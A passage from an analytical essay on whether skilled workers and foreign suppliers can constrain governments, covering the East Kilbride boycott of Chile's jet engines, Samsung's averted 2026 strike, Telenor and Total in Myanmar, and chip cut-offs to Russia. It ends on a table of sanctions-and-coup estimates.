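TSMC's first plant in Arizona suggests that the company can transfer its skills. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the share of usable chips there was no worse than at the flagship plant in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*. But the newest processes still start in Taiwan, so TSMC will probably need another group of Taiwanese engineers to introduce each one that later moves to Arizona.

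TSMC is also about to start installing equipment at its second Arizona plant, the stage of work that the raid interrupted in Georgia. Installation was due to begin there in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third plant in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reported that a Taiwanese minister who visited in May said the company was having trouble getting visas for overseas hires. He gave no details, so it isn't clear whether the problem affected a few specialists or hundreds.

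If immigration agents raided one of these plants, Taiwan would probably find it harder than South Korea did to bring its people home on good terms, because its diplomatic position is weaker. But the engineers would return to a company that urgently needs them, and Washington would have delayed its own effort to depend less on Taiwan.

### What the host can do to people it needs

The raid showed that needing foreign specialists doesn't stop a government from arresting them. The agents, who were enforcing immigration law, may have had different aims from the White House, which wanted factories. It took a week of diplomacy and an intervention by the president to reconcile those aims. Engineers deciding whether to refuse work on political grounds would have to expect at least that much trouble, and their own government might not take their side if they had deliberately broken the host country's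 laws.

A government that detains foreign technicians can do little to make them do useful work. Trump offered the Koreans a chance to stay, but nearly all of them left. A harsher ruler could refuse to let them go, but would still need someone who could tell whether they were doing the job properly. Foreign staff can also ask their home government for help, an option often unavailable to local employees of foreign companies, who came under pressure in Myanmar and Russia.

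Foreign technicians also can't vote, which makes them an easy target for politicians seeking votes. A Republican candidate for Congress in Georgia claimed credit for tipping off ICE about the site. The host government may need the technicians' skills while its voters want them to leave. When Trump later defended bringing in skilled foreigners, some of his supporters attacked him for it.

None of this was a dispute over how Trump held power. Seoul did not ask him to stop immigration raids in general, and the technicians left because they feared for themselves. A president who was overturning an election could try to keep such people at work by leaving them alone. Visa figures from early 2026 suggest a government can make this kind of exception. The Korea Times' *US issuance of nonimmigrant visas for Koreans falls by 8%* (2026) reports that Koreans received an average of 2,027 business and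 tourist visas a month in January and February, up from 1,212 a month in 2025. Student visas fell from 965 a month to 273. Some of this drop is probably seasonal, since most students apply in the summer, but Washington seems to have made entry easier for the Koreans its factories needed without doing the same for others.

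## Workers who could stop supply from abroad: Scotland in the 1970s and Samsung in 2026

The Korean technicians who left Georgia were afraid for themselves and made no demands about American politics. In 1974, engineers at a Rolls-Royce factory in Scotland came much closer to what the hopeful view of foreign dependence needs. They refused to overhaul engines for the Chilean air force because of what Chile's new rulers were doing to Chileans, and neither their employer nor their government had told them to refuse. In May 2026, about 48,000 workers at Samsung, the world's largest maker of memory chips, threatened to stop work for 18 days. A stoppage there could have hurt far more governments than the Scots could, but the workers wanted bigger bonuses.

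### How the refusal at East Kilbride began

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's elected Marxist president. Air force Hawker Hunters, British-built fighters with Rolls-Royce Avon engines, fired rockets into the presidential palace, where Allende died that day. General Augusto Pinochet took power. His regime imprisoned 100,000 people and 3,000 "disappeared", according to *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* (Jones, 2014), a history of union campaigns against it. Trade unions had been among Allende's main supporters, and in December 1973 the regime restricted them by decree.

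Chile sent its Avon engines for overhaul to a Rolls-Royce plant at East Kilbride, ten miles south of Glasgow. A few days after the coup, a union meeting there passed a motion condemning the junta, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018). Robert Somerville, a Communist shop steward (an elected union representative), proposed it.

The details of what happened next come mainly from memory. In January 2018 The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, interviewed Somerville and three other former shop stewards shortly before the premiere of a documentary about them. By their account, an inspector named Bob Fulton picked up the card for his next job in March 1974 and saw that the engine belonged to the Chilean air force. (*Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*, an account by the union IAMAW, dates this to April.) Fulton told Stuart Barr, who wrote "black" on the main parts with a felt-tip pen.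 In British unions, to black something meant to refuse to handle it, so the fitters who saw the word left the parts alone.

Fulton, who had fought in Italy in the Second World War, objected as a Christian, and Barr objected on political grounds. The plant did plenty of other military work, and when the newspaper asked why this job was different, Fulton said the regime was killing trade unionists, and Barr said it had overturned a democratically elected government. None of the governments in the recent disputes over chips gave a reason like Barr's. Barr says in the BBC's *The Scots who stopped air strikes by a violent Chilean dictator* (2019) that the East Kilbride workers had never boycotted anything for political purposes before.

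The number of people who took part depends on whether you count everyone who backed the refusal or only those assigned the job. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, told parliament that about 16 workers were refusing the job, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of debates. Barr objects that the whole factory knew about it, and the stewards recall that their own committee, the works committee and a factory meeting all endorsed the refusal. Only a handful of people would have worked on these engines, but the refusal held because several thousand colleagues would not take their place.

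The refusal also cost Rolls-Royce little. The stewards and managers agreed to set the Chilean engines aside so that other work could continue. According to Hansard, Tony Benn, the industry secretary, said the company had expected about £400,000 of work under the Chilean contract that year. This was a tiny share of its turnover. The state owned Rolls-Royce at the time, so its managers also had to consider the politics of forcing workers to work on the engines.

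### What the British government did

The workers were lucky that their government was already hostile to Pinochet. Labour had returned to power weeks before Fulton picked up the card. On 10 April 1974 James Callaghan, the foreign secretary, announced that Britain would grant no new licences to export arms to Chile, though it would deliver ships that Chile had acquired under existing contracts. On 21 May Wilson announced that Rolls-Royce would, at the government's request, end the overhaul contract on three months' notice, and that supplies of spare parts for the aircraft and their engines would also stop.

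Edward Heath, the Conservative leader, accused Wilson of giving in to Labour's left wing. Another Conservative, Julian Amery, said Wilson had bowed to pressure from Hugh Scanlon, president of the engineering union. Wilson replied that the Cabinet had taken up the matter long before Scanlon intervened, but he also said that the blacking had begun before Scanlon's intervention. According to Hansard, he told parliament two days later that the work was not being done anyway, "because the workers will not do it".

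Wilson had an obvious reason to deny that a union had pushed him. He also had his own reasons to act, since he said Labour had raised the issue in the election campaign. The workers' refusal probably made his decision easier, because the government lost little by ending a contract that nobody would carry out. The parliamentary record does not show whether he would have ended it without their refusal.

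The government was less strict about warships and kept delivering frigates and submarines to Chile, on the grounds that they were finished or nearly so. Wilson quoted a union member's joke that for anyone to use a submarine against Chile's workers, the country must have very big drains. Scanlon asked shipyard workers to boycott the ships too, but they refused. They may have had more to lose, since building a warship employs far more people than overhauling a few engines.

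### How the engines left

In May 1974 Wilson said that Chile would get its engines back, whether or not Rolls-Royce had serviced them, but four stayed at East Kilbride for another four years. The government had ended the contract but had not asked anyone to keep Chile's property, so the workers were more clearly responsible for this part of the boycott. The stewards say there were eight Chilean engines at the plant, though they knew of only four at the time. They eventually agreed to let the company lash the engines together and move them outside, where they rusted from 1975. Barr says the transport unions decided not to move the engines, but Somerville recalls that the head of the workers' own union pressed them to end the boycott.

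By 1978 the dispute had reached Hamilton Sheriff Court, which ruled that the engines belonged to Chile. In June, the Conservative MP Robert Adley complained that the factory was still holding them in defiance of a court order, according to Hansard (1978). He argued that foreign customers would hesitate to send goods to Britain for servicing. The same worry about a supplier's reputation came up when Taiwan threatened to restrict chips to South Africa. Six days after Adley's complaint, according to Hansard, a Labour MP told the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, that most of his party was happy with what the workers had done. Dell answered that the government and the workers both had to obey the law.

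The government issued an export licence on 20 July, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords recorded in Hansard. A week later Callaghan, by then prime minister, said nobody could take the licence back. He added that removing the engines was a commercial matter between Chile and Rolls-Royce, and that he hoped nobody would resort to "subterfuges", according to the transcript in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *House of Commons PQs*.

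Lorries took the engines away before dawn in August, according to Voice for Arran, a local Scottish magazine. The stewards say that the haulage firm was fake, that its lorries had false number plates, and that the police escorted them. The party that had ended the servicing contract in 1974 had now approved the engines' return. The workers had delayed the return for four years, but they could not prevent it once the courts and the government were against them.

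### What the boycott did in Chile

*A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (Bustos Sierra, 2015), an article by the director of the documentary *Nae Pasaran*, makes the best-known claim in its title. Jacobin says the boycott grounded "most" of the air force. According to The Herald, a Chilean air force general admits in the film that for a time the regime had no planes that could fly. A review in Culture Matters describes a milder admission by a former head of the air force, that the boycott significantly affected its capabilities.

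This testimony deserves some weight, because an unrepentant Pinochet officer has no obvious reason to flatter Scottish trade unionists. But the officers were speaking about 40 years later, and the claims about how much of the air force was affected range from half to all of it.

The engines alone can't explain such a large effect. A Hawker Hunter has one engine, so holding back four or eight engines would ground at most that many aircraft. Any wider damage must have come from the loss of overhauls and spare parts for the rest of the fleet. History of War's *Hawker Hunter Mark 71* attributes the decline in working Hunters to Britain's embargo on spares and does not mention the boycott.

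Chile may also have been able to get these engines serviced elsewhere. Jacobin says East Kilbride was the only plant in the world that serviced them. But in May 1974 Heath told parliament that other countries could do the servicing, and another Conservative asked Wilson to confirm that Brazil would take over the Chilean work. Wilson said that was up to Brazil. Heath thought spares would be harder to find than mechanics. If he was right, the government's embargo did more damage than the workers' refusal, although the refusal may have helped bring about the embargo.

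None of this brought down the regime, which lasted until 1990. The coup was already six months old when Fulton saw the job card. Jets had helped Pinochet seize power, but he kept it with soldiers, prisons and a secret police force, which didn't depend on the Hunters. Britain's policy also changed after the Conservatives won the 1979 election. Lord Carrington, the new foreign secretary, proposed lifting the arms embargo, according to an entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chile*. Chile secretly helped Britain in the Falklands War of 1982, and Britain gave it 12 old Hunters, which the Chileans stripped for parts. Chile's updated Hunters stayed in service until 1995.

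The effect on the regime's victims is harder to measure but may have been real. Bustos Sierra reports that the story reached air force officers in prison and gave them hope. Other Chileans who suffered under the regime say something similar in his film. Sharp thought that foreign pressure helps most when it supports a strong resistance at home. In 1974 the Chilean regime was destroying that resistance, so encouragement may have been most of what foreign workers could offer.

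Exiles helped spread the story, but the stewards do not credit them with any part in the original decision. Allende's widow, Hortensia Bussi, praised the workers in Glasgow in 1975, and Somerville later helped refugees to settle in Scotland. Bustos Sierra, whose father had fled to Belgium, heard as a child that the Scots had built barricades around the planes and fought the police, which was untrue. The workers knew little about their effect in Chile. Barr says they had no idea how far-reaching it was. They learned much of it from the film, decades too late to help them decide whether to go on.

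### Samsung's planned strike in May 2026

Samsung is one of only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so its workers could do much more damage abroad than a few engine fitters in Scotland could. In spring 2026 they prepared to strike for higher pay. The main cause, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026), was a deal at Samsung's rival SK hynix, which had agreed in September 2025 to put 10 percent of its operating profit into staff bonuses. Samsung's union asked for 15 percent, an end to the cap on bonuses, and a guarantee of both in employment contracts. Samsung offered 10 percent and a one-off payment, according to Business Standard's *Samsung reaches tentative labour union deal, averting crippling strike*.

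The union planned to strike from 21 May to 7 June. Kwon (2026) reports in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* that its leader, Choi Seung-ho, told a rally in April that 18 days on strike would cost Samsung 18 trillion won (about $12 billion) in operating profit. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok estimated the direct losses at 1 trillion won, but thought the wider cost could reach 100 trillion if Samsung had to destroy partly processed wafers, according to Antena 3's *Angajații Samsung au amânat greva generală, după ce ministrul Muncii a intervenit*, a Romanian report based on CNBC.

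Samsung earned 57.2 trillion won in the first quarter, an average of about 11 trillion every 18 days. By that measure, Choi's figure is roughly right for a complete shutdown, though a little high. Kim's lower figure makes sense only if most production continued, or if he meant 1 trillion a day. The 100 trillion estimate depends on how many wafers would have spoiled, which is unknown because the strike never happened.

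The South Korean government tried hard to prevent the strike. Samsung accounts for 22.8 percent of the country's exports. President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet, without naming the company, that unions could protect their interests but that there had to be a proper limit. When talks failed again on 20 May, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, took over the mediation. The two sides reached a deal at about 10:30 that night, 90 minutes before the strike was due to start, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*.

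South Korea's labour minister also had a stronger power in reserve, an "emergency adjustment" order, which the law allows when a strike threatens the national economy. Strikers must then stop at once and may not resume for 30 days, and the state's labour commission can send the dispute to binding arbitration. Even during a lawful strike, workers must keep up the tasks that prevent damage to equipment and materials, and an employer can ask a court for an injunction to enforce this. These rules could keep many half-finished wafers from spoiling, the danger behind the 100 trillion won estimate.

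Foreign customers knew the workers could disrupt American data centres. Before the deal, the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea warned that a stoppage could worsen shortages and make memory prices less stable. But no buyer could have ended the dispute by changing how it used the chips, because the union had made no demands about their use.

The union won much of what it wanted. Kommersant's *Профсоюз Samsung проголосовал за соглашение с менеджментом* reports that 73.7 percent of voters approved the deal, which set aside 10.5 percent of operating profit for special bonuses in the chip division. Bluewin's *Samsung union accepts agreement on record bonuses* (2026) cites forecasts of up to 600 million won (about €340,000) for each chip worker in 2026.

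### Why a chip worker would find it harder to refuse

Fulton could tell from a job card whose engine was in front of him, and television had already shown what those engines were used for. A Samsung worker can follow news of a coup or a cancelled election abroad just as easily, but neither he nor an engineer at TSMC can tell which government will end up using their chips. ASML's field engineers know whose plant they are working in, but it belongs to a chipmaker, not an army or a police force.

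This also makes it difficult to punish one government alone. The Scottish workers could set aside four engines and keep working on the rest. A memory plant makes much the same product for many customers, so its workers would have to stop supplying all of them or persuade the company to hold back particular orders. The United States would be somewhat easier to target, because most of the world's advanced AI computing is there. But a refusal would still hurt American companies and their customers elsewhere first, and a president could blame the shortage on foreigners.

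Skilled workers are hard to replace in both trades, but a stoppage at Samsung takes far more of them. In Scotland, sixteen people could stop the Chilean work once their colleagues agreed not to step in. The union at Samsung needed tens of thousands, and its members split after it succeeded. Staff in the phone and television division received only 6 million won each, about a hundredth of the largest chip bonuses. Roughly 18,000 people left the union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026), and in early June it lost its status as the majority union. In a stoppage over a foreign government's conduct, workers would have to give up wages for strangers, and many of these workers were unwilling to stay in a union with better-paid colleagues.

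That comparison may be unfair to Samsung's workers. Engineers at East Kilbride cared about their pay too, and bargaining for a bonus doesn't prove that someone has no political convictions. The Scots also had help that Samsung's workers lack. The Scottish union movement had long-standing ties abroad, and the regime's victims included people much like the Scots themselves. Samsung's majority union was about six months old at the time of the deal. Its members might feel the same about foreign trade unionists in prison, but they would have had little time to build the trust and habits needed to sustain a refusal for several years.

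The law has also become stricter. Fulton, Barr, Somerville and the fourth steward, John Keenan, all kept working at Rolls-Royce into the 1990s, but The Herald says the same action would be impossible under current employment law. British unions now have legal protection only for disputes between workers and their own employer, mainly over matters such as pay, conditions and dismissals, so action over a coup in Chile would not be protected.

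South Korean law also protects strikes over working conditions, but the government interprets even this protection narrowly. Kwon reports that after the Samsung deal, the labour ministry issued guidance that bonuses tied to a share of company profit cannot be the object of a labour dispute. Choi told parliament in October 2026 that employers and unions could still discuss how to share profits. But a ministry that doubts workers may strike over profits they helped to make is very unlikely to accept a strike over an election in another country. A worker could still resign, but would lose their salary and would not affect production unless many others resigned too.

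Under the settlement, Samsung will pay the special bonuses partly in its own shares for at least ten years, provided the chip division makes a profit of 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. A long political stoppage could make the division miss those targets, in which case the workers with the most power over the world's AI memory would lose their bonuses as well as their wages.

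## Foreign suppliers after a coup and after an invasion: Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022

The engineers at East Kilbride could refuse to work for General Pinochet partly because his police could not reach them. A company that runs a network or a gas field inside a country lacks that protection. When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, the Norwegian company Telenor had 18 million mobile subscribers there, and the French oil company Total operated the country's largest gas field. Both companies eventually left over the army's conduct, but the network and the field kept operating under other owners. A year after the coup, Russia invaded Ukraine, and TSMC stopped supplying Russian chip designers almost at once.

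The two cases suggest that suppliers react differently when a ruler takes power from his own citizens than when he attacks another state. But the suppliers, laws and stakes also differed, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Telenor under the junta

The army seized power just before a newly elected government was due to take office. Several thousand people died in the protests that followed, and the regime has since imprisoned more than 20,000, according to *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*, a summary in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

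The new rulers gave the phone companies orders from the first day. Telenor published a list of them, starting with a nationwide network shutdown on 1 February that ended the same day. Orders to block Facebook, Twitter and Instagram came within the week, followed by orders to block particular internet addresses. Telenor protested to the regulator but carried out the blocks. On 14 February it announced that it could no longer disclose the orders it received. The mobile data network went down on 15 March and was still off a month later.

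Telenor did resist one order, which was to activate interception equipment that would let the authorities monitor the content of calls and messages. Coconuts' *Telenor exits Myanmar 5 months after military coup*, citing Reuters, says operators had received orders to install the technology in the months before the coup, when an elected government was still in office. Telenor said that activating it would violate Norwegian and EU sanctions, and in February 2022, a year after the coup, it had still not done so.

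The junta responded by restricting the company's managers. The Diplomat (2021) reported that in mid-June 2021 the telecoms regulator issued a confidential order requiring senior executives, foreign or Burmese, to get special permission to leave the country. Myanmar Now, which saw a copy, says the requirement was to apply until the operators activated interception. The junta's investment minister later claimed that it covered only Telenor, because officials wanted to talk to the company's managers in person. Myanmar's generals were apparently using the executives to pressure their employer, whereas the American agents who detained Korean technicians in Georgia were enforcing visa rules.

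Telenor had already written off its Myanmar business in May 2021, at a loss of 6.5 billion kroner ($754 million), according to TeleGeography's *Myanmar Mobile Meltdown*. On 8 July it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm, for $105 million, more than half of it payable over five years. In September Telenor explained that it would not activate the equipment voluntarily and could no longer operate in Myanmar.

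Telenor took much longer to leave Myanmar than to decide to leave. By November 2021 the sale had stalled because the junta wanted a local company to own at least part of the network, according to Bangkok Post's *Telenor sale of Myanmar unit stalls as junta seeks local buyer participation* (2021). In February 2022 Telenor confirmed that some employees, including a Norwegian citizen, still could not leave the country while officials considered the sale. The junta gave its final approval on 18 March, and Telenor completed the sale a week later, nearly 14 months after the coup. Myanmar Now reported that a conglomerate linked to the military was set to own 80 percent of the business.

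The delay may have helped Telenor avoid activating the interception equipment. Its chief executive, Sigve Brekke, told a Norwegian newspaper that the pending sale was possibly the reason it had not done so. If so, the refusal was only temporary. Chris Sidoti, a human rights lawyer, told Myanmar Now that selling because of the travel restrictions would encourage the generals to take hostages.

### The customer records

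Telenor also held records of who had called whom, when, and from where. Campaigners asked it to delete the records or stop the sale. The head of its Asian business replied that the company could not make employees in Myanmar break the law by deleting data, so the records passed to the new owners with the network.

The junta had been getting some of the records from Telenor all along. A class action filed in Norway in April 2026 on behalf of 1,253 customers alleges that the company complied with 96 percent of the junta's data requests, according to The News International's *Norway telecom giant under fire for alleged role in Myanmar junta crackdown*. One of the customers was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and member of parliament whom the junta hanged in 2022. His widow says the authorities arrested him right after accessing his account information, according to Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor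 telecom faces lawsuit for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026).

Telenor says the law required it to hand over the records, and that local staff who refused could have faced prison, torture or the death penalty. It also disputes that its data led to particular abuses, and the courts have not yet settled this. But if the plaintiffs are right, Telenor withheld the more intrusive technology while supplying records that were enough to find people. A partial refusal may do little to protect a regime's opponents when the regime can use something else.

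The Norwegian state owns 54 percent of Telenor, so a democratic government was the main shareholder in a company carrying out a junta's orders. The government has declined to disclose to parliament its discussions with Telenor about the exit, and in December 2025 a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry. In September 2026 Norwegian police searched the company's headquarters and brought a preliminary charge of complicity in crimes against humanity and breach of sanctions law. The same week a court agreed to hear the class action, in which each customer could claim about 100,000 kroner, according to B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026), a Danish report.

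LatestLY's *Telenor Faces Lawsuit for Giving Myanmar Junta Customer Data* quotes a lawyer supporting the case as saying that a win would be the first of its kind against a telecoms company. A win would give companies a legal reason to resist such orders, though their local employees would still be in danger. It might also persuade some to stay out of countries where a coup looks likely. The damages would total about €11 million, far less than the $754 million Telenor wrote off, so the criminal case is probably the greater deterrent.

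### Total's gas field

Total, which renamed itself TotalEnergies in 2021, took almost a year to announce that it would leave Myanmar. It had run the offshore Yadana gas field since the 1990s with the American company Chevron, the Thai company PTTEP and Myanmar's state oil company, MOGE, which the junta now controlled. Campaigners wanted Total to keep the field's revenues from reaching the state through MOGE. In January 2022 Total said it could not do this and could no longer make a sufficiently positive contribution in the country, according to Offshore Engineer's *TotalEnergies 'Definitely' Withdraws from Myanmar* (2022).

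TotalEnergies' contract required six months' notice, so the company left the Yadana gas field on 20 July 2022, more than 17 months after the coup. It received no payment for its stake, which the remaining partners divided in proportion to their holdings. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2022) noted that this increased the junta's share of the field.

The junta kept the workforce that ran the field after the French company TotalEnergies left. TotalEnergies (2022) said it had worked closely with PTTEP, the new operator, to ensure that production continued safely. OGV Energy reports that all of Total's employees in Myanmar were offered the same jobs at the same pay.

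Closing the field would have been a much more serious step. Yadana could produce nearly six billion cubic metres of gas a year. About 30 percent of the gas went to MOGE for use in Myanmar, and 70 percent went to Thailand. A shutdown would have harmed ordinary people in both countries, and Chevron, PTTEP and MOGE would presumably have tried to prevent it. Similarly, if Telenor had switched off its phone network in protest, it would have helped the junta, which was cutting off the internet to hinder protesters.

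Apart from Telenor's refusal over interception, neither company really withheld anything. They sold or gave away their assets, which ended their involvement and whatever leverage they had. The junta ended up with a larger share of the gas and a more compliant owner for the phone network. It may have lost foreign investment and expertise as a result, but those losses would build up slowly, and they didn't prevent it from consolidating its rule while the companies were leaving.

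A chipmaker abroad can stop supplying a customer without having to hand over a factory. But a foreign company that runs data centres inside a country could end up in Telenor's position, where the ruler can hold its staff and insist that its equipment go to a buyer friendly to him.

### Foreign technology firms in Russia before the invasion

Russia held parliamentary elections from 17 to 19 September 2021. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was in prison, but his supporters had a phone app that recommended which candidate to back against the ruling party, United Russia. Russians got the app from Apple's and Google's stores.

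On 19 August the Russian internet regulator ordered the companies to disable the app, according to Meduza (2021), a Russian news site based in Latvia. They did not comply. On 16 September the regulator threatened large fines, and company representatives appeared before a commission of the upper house of parliament. Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021) reports that a Russian official said the representatives could not explain their position. The same day Vasily Piskarev, who chaired a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, warned that the companies' staff could face criminal charges.

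Both companies removed the app the next morning, as voting began. A person close to Google told Fortune (2021) that officials had threatened to imprison its local employees. The New York Times was told that the officials had named particular people. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but several news organisations obtained them separately, and they fit what Piskarev had said in public.

In Russia, Apple also switched off Private Relay, a feature that hides a user's internet address, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple, Google Delete Navalny App on Day of Russian Parliamentary Vote* (2021). The messaging service Telegram removed Navalny's voting bot during the election. Its Russian-born founder, Pavel Durov, said he had followed Apple and Google because they set the terms for app developers, The Moscow Times (2024) reports.

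In this case, the ruler's opponents depended most on foreign suppliers. Apple and Google withdrew the app during a crackdown, which deprived the opposition of it. The monitoring group NetBlocks (2021) confirmed that the app stayed available in every other country it observed. Software companies can cut off one country without affecting others, which makers of memory chips would struggle to do, and the Russian government used this ability to its own advantage.

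Foreign chipmakers kept supplying Russia throughout the crackdown. TSMC was making processors for two Russian designers, Baikal Electronics and MCST, and the Russian military also used MCST's Elbrus chips. At the end of 2021, a few months after the election, Baikal presented a new server processor, the Baikal-S, and was relying on TSMC to make it.

### The withdrawals of 2022

The invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 quickly ended that business. The United States banned exports to Russia of goods including semiconductors and equipment for telecommunications, encryption, navigation and aviation, according to ITPro's *AMD, Intel and TSMC reportedly block chip sales to Russia*. It asked other countries to adopt similar rules and extended the foreign direct product rule to Russia.

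Intel and AMD suspended sales, and TSMC began telling Russian companies that it would not make their chips. Data Center Dynamics reported that the American rules seemed to cover only military and dual-use chips, and that Intel and AMD were believed to have stopped all sales until they could work out which products were affected. ASML was similarly cautious with its American staff in China later that year.

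Taiwan restricted chip exports to Russia in June 2022, more than three months after TSMC had stopped supplying them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Taiwanese companies could no longer send Russia chips that ran faster than 25 megahertz, had more than 144 pins, or had an arithmetic unit working on 32 or more bits at a time. An ordinary laptop processor runs about a hundred times faster than the speed limit, so the rules covered almost every modern processor, including those of Baikal and MCST. In September the United States sanctioned both designers.

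The software and equipment vendors Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Cisco also stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022. Apple, which had removed Navalny's app less than six months earlier, did the same less than a week after the invasion.

Many of these companies went further than the law required, at least at first, and some employees and customers were urging them to. But governments made most of the decisions. TSMC could hardly have kept supplying Baikal once the US government had acted, because its plants rely on American machines. No group of chip workers is known to have stopped supplies by refusing to work on Russian orders, as the fitters at East Kilbride did with Chilean engines.

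### Whether the invasion itself made the difference

Russia is the more useful case for comparing how suppliers respond to domestic repression and to invasion. The same government did both, so differences between countries can't explain why the suppliers' response changed. In 2021, the government had jailed its main opponent and was suppressing his party's work. Apple helped, and TSMC kept its contracts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both companies stopped selling to it.

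But the invasion was also much larger and more sudden than the crackdown. Russian repression had worsened over many years, without the kind of day a coup provides, when a supplier would obviously have had to choose. Western governments might have reacted more strongly in 2021 if Putin had sent tanks against the Russian parliament instead of blocking an app.

Myanmar had that kind of coup, and its foreign suppliers still took more than a year to leave. This may be partly because of where their staff and equipment were. Telenor's were inside the country, so it could not leave quickly without abandoning them. TSMC's engineers and unfinished chips were in Taiwan, so it could withdraw by keeping them there. Apple and Google had staff in Russia in 2021 and gave in when officials threatened those employees. Location would explain much of what happened in both countries even if the difference between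 a coup and an invasion had no effect.

Supplier governments also had more at stake in Ukraine than in Myanmar. Russia was attacking a country that borders the EU, and Taiwan had an interest in hindering any large state that tries to take over a smaller neighbour. Myanmar's generals did not threaten Norway or France. A power grab in a country with a large nuclear arsenal might alarm foreign governments much more than the coup in Myanmar did, but it would also make them more afraid of retaliation.

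Governments responded to what happened inside Myanmar, but more narrowly than to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. European sanctions were Telenor's reason for refusing interception, and Total said its withdrawal complied with the measures the EU adopted in February 2022. Suppliers and their governments tend to respond to domestic abuses by restricting particular equipment, companies and people, whereas after the invasion they tried to stop all of Russia from buying modern processors.

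Myanmar shows only that companies with staff in the country may be slow to act, and Russia shows that companies abroad can stop supplying quickly when the law requires it. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the difference came from the trigger, the suppliers' location or their governments' interests. A better test would be a coup in a country that had attacked nobody and bought its advanced chips from plants abroad. If TSMC and Taiwan's government cut off the new rulers within weeks, that would be the first good example to support the hopeful view that foreign suppliers can constrain a government.

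### What Russia lost and what it replaced

The cut-off badly damaged Russia's efforts to use processors of its own design. Baikal had ordered more than 200,000 chips from TSMC and received about 60,000 before the spring of 2022. In October 2025, its chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, said that over 150,000 finished or half-finished processors were still stuck in Taiwan and that nobody had returned the money, according to www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025). He also conceded that Russia could not make the chips alone.

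In December 2022 the Russian minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, said Russian companies had built 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed chips that year. He said they would have built many more if the processors already ordered had arrived. Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering ‘Russian’ Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022) reports that he admitted Russia had no plant that could make such processors and hoped to start making them by 2028. Russia's main chipmaker, Mikron, could produce 65-nanometre chips, several generations behind TSMC's.

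Baikal considered freezing its server processor, the Baikal-S, because TSMC would not take the order, according to Gizchina's *Russian Company Cancels Production Of Baikal-S Processors Because Of TSMC’s Refusal*. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had been counting on servers that used it. The head of a Russian server company said businesses like his would now have to rely entirely on foreign chips. The embargo thus left Russia more dependent on foreign designs, which it could still buy through intermediaries.

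Russia still bought many Western chips after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, despite export controls. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, found that Hong Kong and China had become the main suppliers of the electronics Russia needs for its weapons, and that most of these still carried Western brands. Estimates of the quantities vary. Kossek and Stewart nevertheless consider the controls effective, because several indicators suggest that buying chips has become more expensive and complicated for Russia.

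The controls also took time to hurt Russia. Tom's Hardware's *New Export Rules to Leave Russia Without Chips* predicted this when the rules were introduced, citing stockpiles, licences that American officials would still consider case by case, and consumer goods such as smartphones, which the rules mostly did not restrict. A government that suspects a cut-off is coming can lengthen the delay by buying early, as Chinese chipmakers did with ASML's machines.

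China may eventually make chips for Russia as well as serve as a route for smuggling them. Exovera's *Baikal Chipmaker* (2025) examines signs of a concealed link between Baikal and Chinese chipmaking, and argues that slightly older manufacturing technology could help Russia get around the restrictions while regulators concentrate on the newest. The link has not been proven, and Evdokimov was still complaining about his missing processors several months later. But a cut-off works best when every capable supplier joins it, and by 2022 China had plants that could make chips like some of Baikal's.

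Putin stayed in power despite all this, and began another six-year term in May 2024, three months after Navalny died in prison. Restrictions on chips may have made his war more expensive, but his control of the police, courts and television never depended on Baikal processors. Russia is therefore a weak test of what would happen to a ruler whose police and ministries ran on AI and needed new chips to keep working.

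### What sanctions do to rulers on average

Studies of more countries give a better idea of whether outside pressure removes rulers. They cover sanctions in general, such as trade bans and asset freezes, so they apply only indirectly to a halt in chip supplies.

Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d’État*, starts from the choice facing people who might overthrow a ruler. They act if they expect to do better from a coup than from leaving things as they are. Their expected payoff is

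E(U) = p × B + (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the coup succeeds, B is what they gain if it does, and C is what happens to them if it fails, usually something terrible. Sanctions can make a coup more attractive by reducing the money a ruler has for buying the loyalty of officers and officials. They can also make it less attractive if the country rallies around its leader against a foreign enemy, or if businesses close to him profit from replacing imports. The theory alone doesn't say which effect is larger.

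Langer used data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, with 5,219 observations that each cover one country in one year. Sanctions were in force in 1,057 of those observations. There were 183 coups, including failed attempts, and 86 succeeded. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the yearly probability of a coup when the United States or European countries had sanctions in place the year before.

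| Years and countries | Any coup | Successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–2013, without controls for political conditions | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1972–2013, with those controls | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.1 (weakly significant) |
| 1972–1991, with those controls | −2.7 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |
| 1992–2013, with those controls | +1.7 | +2.1 |
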